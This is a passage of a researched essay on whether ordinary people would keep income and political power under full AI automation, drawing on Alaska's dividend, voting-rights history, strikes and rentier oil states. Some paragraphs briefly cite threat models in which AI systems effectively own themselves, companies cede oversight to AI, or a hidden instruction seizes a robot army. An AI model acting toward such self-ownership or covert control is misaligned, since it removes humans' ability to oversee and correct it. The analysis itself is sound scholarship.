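The token tax has a serious gap. To avoid distorting investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. A company that replaced its clerks with AI agents would pay no token tax, while a student who asked a chatbot for help with an essay would. The exemption may be good tax design, since economists generally prefer not to tax what businesses buy from one another, but it leaves most of the tax advantage of replacing workers, which a robot tax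 was meant to remove. Companies that run models on their own machines would also be hard to tax, a problem Irwin and colleagues leave for future research.

The revenue would also be modest. To pay each adult \$40,000 a year, a 10% tax would have to apply to \$108 trillion of annual sales, more than three times US GDP. A general consumption tax looks like a better main source of revenue because it would cover cars and restaurant meals as well as chatbots, whether people or machines produced them.

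### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has run the longest test of a public fund that pays everyone. In 1976, shortly before large oil revenues arrived, its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, who has lived there for a full calendar year. The first dividend was \$1,000, and later ones have ranged from \$331 in 1984 to \$3,284 in 2022, which included a one-time payment for energy costs.

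The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied the Alaska dividend's effect on work by comparing the state with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Their explanation is that some people work less when they get money, but everyone's extra spending creates jobs in places like shops and restaurants.

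This is good evidence that small payments don't make people stop working. It can't show what would happen if the payments replaced wages, because \$2,000 a year is too little to live on in Alaska. Jobs that depend on extra spending could also go to machines in a more automated economy.

The politics of the dividend are more relevant to full automation. For decades, cutting it looked impossible. In a 1999 advisory referendum, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Then oil prices fell, the state ran large deficits, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Residents got \$1,022 instead of roughly \$2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. It found that the constitution protects the fund's principal, but that the dividend is subject to the yearly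 budget like any other spending.

Since 2018, legislators have also used the fund's earnings to run the state, so larger dividends leave less money for schools and the police. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year on a promise of full dividends. In 2019 he vetoed more than \$400 million of other spending, and opponents started a campaign to remove him from office. The old formula for the dividend is still law, but legislators don't follow it. In 2025 it would have paid each resident well over \$3,000, but they got \$1,000.

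Some Alaskans have proposed protecting the dividend itself by writing it into the constitution. The state hasn't done so, partly because it has no income tax and would need one, or deep spending cuts, to replace the money it saves by paying smaller dividends. Cutting the dividend costs a poor family of four as much as a rich one, while an income tax would take more from the rich.

Alaska's Permanent Fund was worth more than \$80 billion in 2025, or roughly \$110,000 per resident. A 4% payout would give each resident about \$4,400 if the state spent none of it on anything else. Alaskans still own the assets, but they have lost much of the payment. It is harder to say whether a government would keep paying people whose work it didn't need, because most Alaskans still work and the state still needs them.

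### Income without control

Alaskans have no direct say in what the state's Permanent Fund buys. The governor appoints its trustees, who choose the investments. People can thus receive income from an asset without controlling it, as many shareholders do.

Shareholders can direct a company only if their votes bind its managers. Many people own shares through an index fund, which usually votes on their behalf. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but controls most of the votes, so he can win a vote even if every other shareholder opposes him. United Airlines' employees once owned more than half of the company but chose only three of its twelve directors.

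Customers influence production in proportion to what they can spend. As income moves from wages to shares, the richest households gain influence over what companies make, but they also spend less of each extra dollar than poorer households do. Peck and Phillips cite Federal Reserve research finding that an extra dollar of stock-market wealth leads to only about a cent of spending. Most of the gain stays invested, where managers have more influence over its use than shoppers do.

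Breakaway would further weaken outside control. A company that needs investors' money has to persuade them that its plans are good. If it can pay for its expansion from its own earnings, investors can't block the expansion by withholding money, although they can still try to replace the managers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to rivals that let AI systems make faster investment and purchasing decisions. Some AI systems might in effect own themselves. Under relative disempowerment, when people are comfortable but have little control, a growing share of the economy could serve AI operations that don't benefit them.

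If people own the economy, automation alone doesn't explain why it would produce things that no person wants. When a company buys electricity for a data centre, its shareholders have a claim on the profits. Relative disempowerment therefore also requires either that a few owners want very different things from everyone else or that owners have lost control of their companies. The first already happens to some extent. The second is a larger claim, which the separation of ownership from control in today's companies makes plausible but doesn't prove.

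Relative disempowerment can become absolute, leaving people unable to secure necessities. Suppose total spending in an economy rises from 100 to 1,000, while spending by ordinary households rises from 70 to 140. Their share of spending falls from 70% to 14%. If the energy supply is fixed and every buyer spends the same fraction of its budget on energy, the price rises tenfold, and households get only a fifth as much energy as before despite spending twice as much on it. If the energy supply also grew tenfold, they would get twice as much as before.

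Kulveit and colleagues describe another way people could lose necessities. If households make up only a small part of demand, companies may stop maintaining the supply chains that bring them food and fuel. Entertainment might still be nearly free, because producing it takes little besides compute.

A basic income that rises with consumer prices would protect people only if the price index gave enough weight to land, food and energy. Owning these things directly is safer. A family that owns its home, the land under it and some solar panels doesn't have to outbid a data centre for them each month, as long as it can pay the property tax and the courts still enforce its title.

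## How being needed has given ordinary people political power

Families that live on their shares and solar panels need a government that enforces their ownership, and those that live on public payments need one that keeps paying. Both therefore need some power over the government, which in a democracy comes mainly from the vote. Rulers who let more people vote usually give up some of their own power. One explanation for why they did so is that they needed things ordinary people could withhold, such as labour, taxes, military service and obedience to orders. If so, machines that supply the same things could weaken the vote as well as lower wages.

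### When elites accept elections

The Princeton political scientist Carles Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, starts from the fact that elections work only if the losers accept the result. In his account, a group accepts democracy when it expects to do better under elections than under authoritarian rule after paying the cost of imposing it:

$$D > A - C$$

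Here $D$ is what the group expects to have under democracy, $A$ is what it would have under authoritarian rule, and $C$ is the cost of keeping everyone else out of power.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rich elite has 100 under a dictatorship, before paying for repression, and 70 under democracy, because voters tax it. If repression costs 40 in guards and lost output, the elite would keep only 60 under a dictatorship, so it accepts democracy. If machines cut the cost of repression to 10, it would keep 90 and no longer accept democracy. The elite prefers dictatorship whenever repression costs less than 30.

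The effect on democracy depends on which costs the machines cut. Suppose 10 of the original 40 pays for guards, and the other 30 is output lost when people strike, emigrate or work badly because they hate the government. Robot police that halve the cost of guards reduce the total only to 35, so the elite still prefers democracy, which leaves it with 70 rather than 65. The total falls to 10 only if machines also do most of the work, so that unhappy workers cost the elite 5 instead of 30. With these numbers, machines that replace miners and clerks threaten democracy more than machines that replace police.

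### Strikes

Strikes give workers the most leverage when many other people depend on what they produce. In *Carbon Democracy*, Timothy Mitchell (2023) traces modern democracy partly to coal, whose supply was so easy to disrupt that Western elites became vulnerable to mass demands. The industry needed huge numbers of workers, and in Columbia News's summary of his argument, a general strike could shut down the entire system.

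Belgium, which had many coal miners, is a good example. In early 1893, only about 137,000 Belgians could vote in national elections, because voters had to pay a minimum amount of tax. When parliament rejected votes for all men that April, the workers' party called a general strike, and miners and factory workers walked out. Within about a week, parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, which increased the electorate tenfold, but it gave extra votes to men with property or education. The workers struck again for equal votes in 1902 and lost.

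Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, describe earlier statistical research that found strikes went together with voting reforms in 12 western European countries between 1880 and the Second World War. They warn that the same political conditions might have caused both. The strike records also start too late to cover many of the major reforms.

Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, compared mass protest movements from 1900 to 2006 by which social group dominated them. Movements of industrial workers were the most likely to be followed by democracy, while peasant movements rarely were. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), the academic version of the study, they call the result for industrial workers very robust and the evidence for the middle class mixed. They attribute the workers' success partly to strikes and partly to unions, contacts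 abroad and political parties, which helped workers coordinate. Peasants were needed too, because they grew food, but they found it harder to act together.

Until machines can replace strikers altogether, automation concentrates the leverage that strikes provide among fewer workers, which may be almost as bad for everyone else as if no workers had it. Belgian miners who wanted the vote were demanding a right that millions of other men also lacked. If 500 technicians could switch off a country's power supply, they could demand enormous salaries, but they would have little reason to spend their leverage on other people's rights.

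Mitchell sees the move from coal to oil as a loss of this kind, because oil helped limit democracy. Yet western Europeans kept the vote when their countries replaced much of their coal with oil after the Second World War. Miners lost leverage, but car workers, dockers and train drivers could still strike, so we can't tell from this change what happens when nobody can strike.

### Taxes

Governments can collect taxes by force, but they rely on most people paying without constant coercion, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. A government that depends on taxes from work also gains when its people are healthy and skilled. When it suddenly needs more money, usually for a war, taxpayers can ask for something in return.

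Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years, until 1640, when he needed it to raise money to fight the Scots. Parliament used that need to pass a law requiring the king to call it at least once every three years. But its members mostly represented landowners and merchants, and the episode did little for people too poor to pay much tax.

Taxes may have helped to extend the vote later. In its review of theories about the rise of democracy, *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites research suggesting that citizens demanded the vote in return for paying higher war taxes. This is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than for strikes. Taxes can also justify a very unequal vote. From 1849 to 1918, Prussia divided its voters into three classes that each paid a third of the taxes and had equal weight in elections. At the start, the top class contained about 5% of the voters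 and the bottom class more than 80%.

Prussia is a worrying precedent for an economy in which the owners of machines pay most of the taxes, because the owners would have leverage over the government. Kulveit and colleagues add that if people live on public payments, the government gains economic leverage over them. Suppose a household receives \$40,000 a year from the government and pays \$6,000 of it back in consumption taxes. If the household joins a tax strike, the government can stop the payment and be \$34,000 a year better off.

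Irwin and colleagues also fear that governments funded by taxes on AI would neglect their citizens, so they want governments to pass measures like the token tax while they still have a reason to. Acting early makes sense, but the tax itself would replace revenue from work with revenue from AI. It could fund people's incomes without restoring the leverage they had as taxpaying workers.

### Military service

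Rulers who fight with mass armies need men who will turn up and not desert. The German sociologist Max Weber argued that elites who needed ordinary men to fight had to "put arms, and along with arms political power, into their hands".

In 1912, while Italian conscripts were fighting in Libya, Giovanni Giolitti's government extended the vote to almost all men. Men who couldn't read could vote at 30, or at 21 if they had done military service. Britain also tied the vote to service in 1918, when it let men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21 and took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years.

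Von Knebel notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, but rewarding soldiers seems to be one of the less common ways that war leads to democracy. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 270 democratisations since 1800 and concluded that a wish to motivate people to fight probably played a part in about 5% of them, averaging over eight definitions of democratisation. More often, a lost war discredited the rulers, as it did Argentina's generals after the Falklands, or the winners imposed elections. Treisman also cites a study of 38 cases in which war came before democracy, where the evidence suggested that the war had caused the reforms in only five.

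Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to voting reforms in Europe. But their estimate of the First World War's effect went from negative to positive when they changed how they controlled for trends common to all countries, so that estimate deserves little weight.

Von Knebel expects drones to reduce governments' need for soldiers, though not to replace them all soon, and thinks the vote will then lose its purpose of compensating people for conscription. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963 and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from the people it no longer called up. Both still needed them as workers and taxpayers, so this is only modest evidence that people can keep the vote once governments no longer need them as soldiers.

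### People who carry out orders

Even a dictator who doesn't need popular support needs people to make arrests, guard prisons and fire on crowds. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this limits governments. A government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its police and soldiers come from, and the police and soldiers can refuse particular orders.

In 1988 Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler, lost a referendum on whether to extend his rule. According to other members of the junta, he demanded a state of emergency and they refused. In Guatemala in 1944, government candidates received about 4,000 more votes than people had cast, and disgusted officers overthrew the dictator. Treisman judges that, on average, 26% of democratisations came about partly because rulers needlessly alienated their army or security forces.

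The leverage that comes from a government's need for armed force belongs mainly to soldiers and police, who can just as easily use it to overthrow a democracy. Other citizens benefit from it when soldiers are unwilling to shoot them. An unarmed crowd that can't defeat an army can still force soldiers to choose between shooting and disobeying orders.

Von Knebel found little support for the theory that rulers gave people the vote because the spread of guns had made repression too dangerous. Some people think guns protect citizens in this way, but countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed help from NATO's air force to remove Muammar Gaddafi. Supporters of the theory reply that armed citizens don't have to win. They only have to make repression harder, which in Boix's terms would raise $C$. That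 could be true in some cases, but von Knebel concludes that fear of an armed population was probably not the main reason for democracy.

Machines could remove rulers' need for people willing to enforce their orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* describes a dictator who builds an army and police force of totally loyal robots and drones. These machines could also make coups more likely, because someone could seize the whole army at once through a hidden instruction or a cyberattack. A coup would not give ordinary people a say either, because the robots would be no more likely to hesitate in front of a crowd under a usurper than under the president.

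Surveillance may matter sooner than robot soldiers. Boix explains that dictators lack information about their people, who have good reason to fake their support. A government that knows who its opponents are can arrest a few organisers before a protest instead of shooting hundreds of people during one, which is cheaper and causes less outrage. China had 176 million surveillance cameras in 2017. Computers can watch far more footage than police officers can, which makes existing cameras more useful.

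Rebels could also get autonomous weapons. Von Knebel considers a future in which these weapons are so widely available that governments again have reason to appease their people. But terrorists and criminals would have access to them as well, which makes this an unattractive way to protect democracy.

### Bargains, revolts and mistakes

Lord Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the Reform Act of 1832, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson turned this idea into a theory. In their theory, when the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can promise them money, but the poor know that the rich may break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is more convincing because it is hard to take back and lets them vote for redistribution themselves.

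Aidt and Jensen tested whether fear of revolution led European governments to extend the vote between 1820 and 1938. Unrest at home is a poor measure of the threat, because whatever causes the unrest may also cause reform. They therefore counted revolutionary events in other countries, which would have frightened a government without being caused by its own politics. In western Europe, one more event abroad raised the share of potential voters who could vote by just under 2 percentage points in the short run. It also increased the odds of a major reform that year by 108%. Such reforms happened in less than 4% of the years they studied, so the chance of one rose from roughly 4% to 8%.

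Nearby revolutions had more effect than distant ones, which suggests that a Europe-wide change of mood doesn't fully explain the result. But ideas also travel more easily to nearby countries. A revolution in Paris could frighten the government in Brussels, inspire its opponents, or persuade some ministers that the opponents were right, and it is hard to tell these effects apart.

Treisman is much more sceptical that bargains explain democracy. Only about 5% of his cases fit the theory that elites gave people the vote to prevent a revolution. About 29% fit at least one of five theories in which rulers share power deliberately, including the theory about soldiers. In 74% of cases, rulers made mistakes that probably helped bring about democracy, usually while trying to hold on to power. In 1848, for example, Louis-Philippe of France refused his former prime minister's advice to add "fifty or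 a hundred thousand new electors", and lost his throne.

These percentages depend on Treisman's judgement of what rulers could have done better, though a second researcher who checked 14 of the cases mostly agreed. Treisman also studied only cases that ended in democracy. Many dictators make mistakes and survive, so the 74% doesn't show how dangerous a mistake is.

Treisman's findings seriously weaken the theory that elites calmly calculated what they needed from the poor. They do less damage to the claim that ordinary people had leverage, because mass unrest came before at least three quarters of the democratisations he studied. Louis-Philippe underestimated the Parisians, which mattered only because they could overthrow him, and a ruler with loyal machines could make the same mistake and stay on the throne.

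Machines might also help dictators make fewer mistakes, by detecting plots or predicting that they would lose a referendum. However, many of these rulers ignored good advice. Moussa Traoré of Mali told ministers who warned him of unrest that they were "panicking for nothing", and he might have dismissed a computer's warning too.

### Whether growth would protect democracy

Boix doesn't expect AI to end democracy in rich countries, even though it may make them much less equal. One reason is that elites care less about taxes as they get richer. Suppose the elite in the earlier example has 1,000 instead of 100 but still pays 30 in taxes under democracy. If repression costs 10, the elite keeps 990 under a dictatorship and 970 under democracy. It still gains 20 by abolishing elections, but that is 2% of its after-tax income instead of 29%.

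A gain of 2% justifies very little risk. Suppose the elite cares about percentage changes in its income, and a failed attempt to seize power would cost it half of what it has under democracy. With an income of 100, it would accept up to about a 27% chance of failure, but with an income of 1,000 it would accept only about 3%.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that taxes stay at 30 when income grows tenfold. If voters keep taking 30% of the elite's income, the elite keeps 700 under democracy and 990 under a dictatorship, so it gains 41% by abolishing elections. Taxes in rich countries rose much faster than income during the twentieth century. Under full automation, most people would also depend on taxes or public funds for their income, and would probably vote for more of both. Growth would then protect democracy only if the elite became so rich that it hardly cared about losing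 even a large share.

Boix does have evidence, though. Democracies broke down 69 times between 1800 and 2007, but never in a country with an income per person above \$10,000 (in 1996 dollars). He also cites research on countries since 1900 that found inequality no longer endangers democracy once a country is highly developed. The record is weaker now, because Hungary was above that income when it slid so far in the 2010s that the research institute V-Dem stopped classifying it as a democracy. More importantly, all the rich democracies in these data still needed their people to work, so we can't tell from the data whether democracy was protected by wealth or by the leverage of the people who produced it.

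Boix is also optimistic because he expects elections to make politicians respond if automation hurts most voters. Politicians who want to win will offer retraining or income support, or even block the technology. He adds that this works only if the shock isn't too abrupt and wealthy donors don't control the politicians. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. They gave about as much as trade unions in the 1980s, but four times as much as the unions by 2012. Boix is more pessimistic about poorer countries, which may lose factories to automated plants in rich ones, and about existing dictatorships, where no election forces the rulers to respond.

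### Whether democracy is a passing phase

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, thinks democracy may be temporary. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and democracy has been common for only about 200 of them. Ancient Greek democracy disappeared after a couple of centuries. He estimated a roughly 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming that people and states still exist.

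The historical pattern is weak evidence by itself. Christianity and Islam also spread quickly at first, and they have lasted far longer than two centuries. One reader of Garfinkel's argument suggested staying closer to 50% until someone has counted how many trends that last 200 years continue for much longer.

Garfinkel's economic argument is stronger. Voters in a farming society can divide a landlord's estate into small farms without losing much of the harvest. If they divide up a car factory, it stops making cars, and the owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial elites therefore had less to fear from voters than landlords did, and they also needed educated workers and faced large crowds in cities. Garfinkel expects automation to reverse this. A government could transfer shares in an automated factory while the machines kept running, and if nobody worked, higher taxes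 couldn't discourage work. Voters would then have good reason to demand more, while elites would lose their reasons to give in. In Boix's condition, $D$ and $C$ would fall together.

Boix and von Knebel disagree about how easily owners could escape those demands. Boix thinks that digital know-how can move abroad, which limits taxes and makes owners less afraid of elections. Von Knebel worries that data and compute may be as hard to move as oil fields. Both are partly right, since a company can copy a program to another country in minutes but can't move a mine or a power station. The more easily owners can leave, the less voters can get from them, so owners' ability to leave would protect elections partly by making them less useful to people without property.

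Von Knebel's review also considers why democracies have lasted. They have tended to grow faster, win more of their wars and make better use of information than dictatorships. Soviet planners, for example, couldn't process enough information to run the economy well. Von Knebel expects automation to erode all these advantages, because machines could do research, fight and process information for any government. He considers the automation of work and rising inequality the greatest threats to democracy.

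That conclusion is only as sound as the theories behind it. Von Knebel focused on transitions that rulers started or assisted, and left out revolutions. If Treisman is right, rulers deliberately chose democracy in only about a quarter of cases. Von Knebel also admits a problem with the theory that industrialists accepted democracy because they wanted educated workers. Public schools took decades to produce benefits, which went to all employers, so a single factory owner had little reason to support the schools.

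Kulveit and colleagues describe how a democracy could fade without anyone abolishing it. Governments would automate their offices, courts and armies because rival countries were doing so, and because machines are cheaper than officials and don't take bribes. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens would find government harder to understand or influence.

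These incentives don't fully determine what a government does. Politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to listen to voters even if the government doesn't need their taxes, which is why Boix thinks elections can sustain themselves. His view can't be tested against history, because until now voters have always been needed for something besides their votes.

### People who vote without being needed

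Democracy has also come about for reasons other than ordinary people's leverage. Foreign powers imposed it on some countries, as the United States did while occupying Japan after 1945. In 1871 Bismarck, though no democrat, wanted France to elect an assembly because he thought a peace treaty with unelected leaders wouldn't last. In Treisman's study, most rulers who deliberately chose democracy did so for reasons such as foreign occupation or international pressure.

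Women's suffrage is even harder to explain by leverage. Swiss women worked on farms and in factories for generations, but they couldn't vote in national elections until 1971, when Swiss men approved the change in a referendum. By then opinions had changed and nearly every other European country had already given women the vote, but Switzerland didn't suddenly need women more. The main statistical evidence above is little help here, because Aidt and Jensen studied votes for men and Treisman left women's suffrage out of his definitions. Being needed isn't enough to get the vote either, since many migrant workers do needed work in countries where they can't vote.

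Pensioners, students, full-time parents and people too ill to work all vote on the same terms as everyone else. This is evidence that people don't lose their political rights when employers stop needing them.

People who don't work may keep their political rights because other people are needed. If a government took the vote from pensioners, their working children could strike, and soldiers might refuse to act against their own parents. Most people also move in and out of work during their lives, so taking rights from those without jobs would probably make everyone else feel insecure too.

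Living among people who were needed didn't always protect those who weren't. Until 1918, British men who received poor relief generally lost the vote, even though Britain needed millions of workers. Until 1945, Sweden had a similar rule for people who depended permanently on poor relief. Both countries abolished these rules as workers gained political power. Workers may have protected people without jobs because they could imagine being in the same position. A simpler explanation is that people came to believe poverty was no reason to lose the vote.

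The two explanations lead to different predictions about full automation. If pensioners are safe only because workers support them, they would lose that protection along with everyone else once nobody's work was needed. But if the reason is that most people now think every adult should vote, the vote could survive as long as that belief does and the people who control the machines either share it or can't act without people who do.

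## What protects citizens whose work the state does not need

Some states already live mainly on income such as oil revenue, not on taxing their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Relatively few workers can produce the oil, and the economist Hazem Beblawi wrote that in such a state "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent", while everyone else helps to distribute or spend it. Rentier states are the nearest observed case of a government that doesn't need most of its citizens to work.

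### How oil revenue could keep rulers in power

Researchers who study the Middle East have proposed several ways oil could help rulers govern without democracy. A government with oil can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends their money. It can buy support with jobs, subsidies and cheap housing. It can also pay police and soldiers to suppress any remaining opposition.

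Gulf governments used both money and force during the Arab uprisings of 2011. Saudi Arabia, which doesn't tax its citizens' wages, announced about \$130 billion of extra spending, much of it on housing and public employees. Bahrain's rulers put down mass protests with help from Saudi and Emirati forces and with their own security forces, which included many foreign recruits. Because foreign recruits have few relatives among the protesters, they are the closest example so far of police who never hesitate to use force against them.

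The evidence that low taxes keep people quiet is weaker. The political scientist John Waterbury found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but had rarely led people to demand representation. Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax to 15% in 2020 and still has no elected parliament.

### Whether oil hinders democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested these ideas on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and examined whether a country's exports of oil and other fuels, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He accounted for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, and its membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

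Raising fuel exports by one standard deviation, a measure of how much countries typically differ, lowered the score by 0.49 points. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Oil lowered the score more in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new field exporting \$10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was \$800, but by only 0.16 points if it was \$8,000.

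Exports of food and other crops didn't make countries less democratic. Farming needs many workers, so this fits the theory that rulers share power with people whose work they need. But farming also brings governments less revenue than oil does, which could explain the same result. Mining helps to separate the two explanations because mines employ few people. Ross found that exports of other minerals harmed democracy at least as much as oil exports did, but later studies found the effect only for oil, which earns far more. That suggests the government's revenue matters more than how few workers it needs.

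Ross also tested how oil has its effect. If low taxes explain part of it, the effect should shrink once the analysis allows for taxes, and it shrank by 17%. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7%, and allowing for military spending by 6%. These measures were crude, but most of the effect remained unexplained. The influence of taxes also faded within two or three years.

Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that no such list of variables captures. One remedy is to compare each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything that doesn't change, such as its location. Ross reported in a footnote that when he tried this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

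Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built a 2011 study of 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 around that objection. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic, and in some tests countries became slightly more democratic as their oil income rose. They also examined each of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, and only eight followed the pattern expected if resources harmed democracy.

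In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that oil became harmful only around 1980. Before 1918, no country produced as much as \$100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars), and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, Western companies also kept much of the profit from oil produced in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

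From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparison found little sign that oil hindered democracy because most oil states also became somewhat more democratic. But like a drug trial without a control group, it didn't account for how quickly countries without oil were changing, so we can learn little from it about whether oil slowed the others.

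The size of the effect is less certain because it depends heavily on when the change is assumed to have begun. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra \$2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Even with the 1984 date, oil explains only about 4.5% of the variation over time in the scores of authoritarian oil states.

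Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) used three measures of democracy and civil rights and found no robust long-run effect. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link overall, but the link varied a good deal between regions and between countries with different institutions.

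Countries that run low on oil provide another test, because their governments have to rely on their people again. Of 36 countries whose production declined for at least ten years, 33 were more democratic ten years after the peak. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to other countries. Overall, the evidence suggests a real but modest effect, which a country's history can easily outweigh.

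### Comfortable citizens with little power

Irwin and colleagues compare AI with oil and write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". This was close to true in Venezuela during the worst years of its economic collapse, but it is wrong about the other two countries. The World Bank classifies both as high-income, and people there live about as long as Americans. Some Saudis are poor, but citizens get free schooling and health care, and many have secure government jobs. The poorest residents are mostly migrant workers.

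The smaller Gulf monarchies resemble a fully automated economy in that citizens do little of the work. In Qatar, foreigners make up about 95% of the workforce. They build the roads, staff the hospitals and clean the houses, while citizens live largely on gas revenue, either directly or through government salaries. The migrants have no political rights even though the country depends on their work, and the citizens, who live well, have little say in government either.

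In 2021 Qatar let its citizens elect two thirds of its legislative council for the first time. Three years later, about 90% of voters in a referendum approved abolishing the elections. Kuwait's parliament had much more power, including the right to question and remove ministers, but in 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution. Citizens of both countries kept their benefits. Their situation is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

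Even citizens' comfort depends on the ruler. If a state with a million citizens divides \$40 billion of oil revenue equally, each gets \$40,000. If it strips 50,000 people of their citizenship, the others get about \$42,100 each. A state funded by taxes has the opposite incentive. If the average citizen pays \$15,000 in tax and receives \$12,000 in services, losing 50,000 citizens costs the state \$150 million a year. Since 2024, Kuwait has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis. The government says it is correcting fraud and abuse, so money may not be the reason, but it could revoke their citizenship without losing workers it depended on.

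Oil may not be why the Gulf is undemocratic. Its ruling families were in power before the oil boom, and Britain protected several of them. When Ross allowed for anything else that sets the Arabian Peninsula apart, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60%.

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, when its constitution was already 155 years old and women as well as men had been voting for over half a century. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the state brought the oil under political control by taking part in production, taxing it heavily and later setting up a fund. That fund is now worth more than \$350,000 per Norwegian. PESD, a Stanford University energy programme, reports that Norwegian governments could also curb the state oil company, Statoil. In 1985, for example, the state took over a large part of Statoil's stakes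 in oil fields, partly because politicians feared it was becoming too powerful.

Norway never stopped needing its people after it found oil, although good institutions usually get the credit for protecting its democracy. Most working-age Norwegians have jobs, and they pay income tax and a 25% value-added tax. In the mid-1990s, fuel exports were worth 13% of Norway's GDP, compared with 46% of Kuwait's. Norway is good evidence that voters can keep control of an enormous windfall while the state depends on their work, but it doesn't show whether they could if the state no longer did.

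### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued in a 2025 essay that AI could do to rich democracies what oil has done to countries like Kuwait. They call this the intelligence curse (summarised in Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Rulers funded by oil don't need educated and productive citizens, so they have less reason to provide schools, infrastructure or freedom. If owners of capital could produce anything by renting AI workers, every industry would become like oil, and people in rich countries would lose the leverage they get from being essential to production.

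In one way the danger is greater than the comparison with oil implies, because even oil states need some people. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the modern idea of a rentier state in 1970 to describe Iran under the shah, who spent much of the oil money on his army. In late 1978, oil workers went on strike and cut production by more than half, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the government fell, though a liberal democracy did not replace it. The shah had clearly depended on a few tens of thousands of oil workers and on soldiers willing to fight for him. A government with autonomous oil fields and weapons would not need those workers or soldiers.

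Oil states also depend on other countries to buy their oil and sometimes to defend them. An American-led coalition freed Kuwait from Iraqi occupation in 1991, and the emir, under pressure at home and from abroad, let Kuwaitis elect a parliament again the following year. A country that produced everything it needed would have less reason to care what its allies thought, though few countries have all the minerals this would require.

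But most oil states found their oil before they had strong democratic institutions, while the countries that lead in AI include some of the oldest democracies. Andersen and Ross cite studies that found oil helps dictatorships survive but has no effect, on average, on countries that are already democratic. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, describe a similar view, that resource wealth stabilises whatever system a country already has. If AI revenue works the same way, it might make existing democracies more secure.

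Venezuela shows that being a democracy when oil money arrives is not enough to protect citizens. It had been a democracy for 40 years when voters elected Hugo Chávez in 1998. When employees of the state oil company went on strike in 2002, he fired about 18,000 of them and kept power. A long rise in oil prices then helped him pay for popular social programmes while he took control of the courts. Democracy had already been losing support, so oil wasn't the only cause of its decline.

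It also matters who owns the source of wealth. Oil did little harm to democracy while foreign companies took most of the profit, but became harmful after governments took over the industry. Private companies own most AI today, and governments get only what they can tax. That makes a rentier state less likely. But it may transfer power to the companies, because a government that depends on a few taxpayers has to keep them happy.

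Public ownership can help democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American countries with oil have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning argues that oil revenue lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear elections. AI would have this effect only if the public owned a good part of it from the start. If a few people owned it, they would have to pay to support everyone else, and so would have more to gain from ending elections.

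Drago and Laine are right about the incentive. But the evidence from oil is mostly about how dictatorships last, and we can infer much less from it about whether long-established democracies would collapse.

### Roles that the law can make necessary

The law can make people necessary even when the economy doesn't. If the law requires a government to win a majority of votes to take office, a jury's verdict to imprison someone and a legislature's consent to spend money, the government needs voters, jurors and legislators, however good machines become. The difficulty is stopping the government from ignoring these rules.

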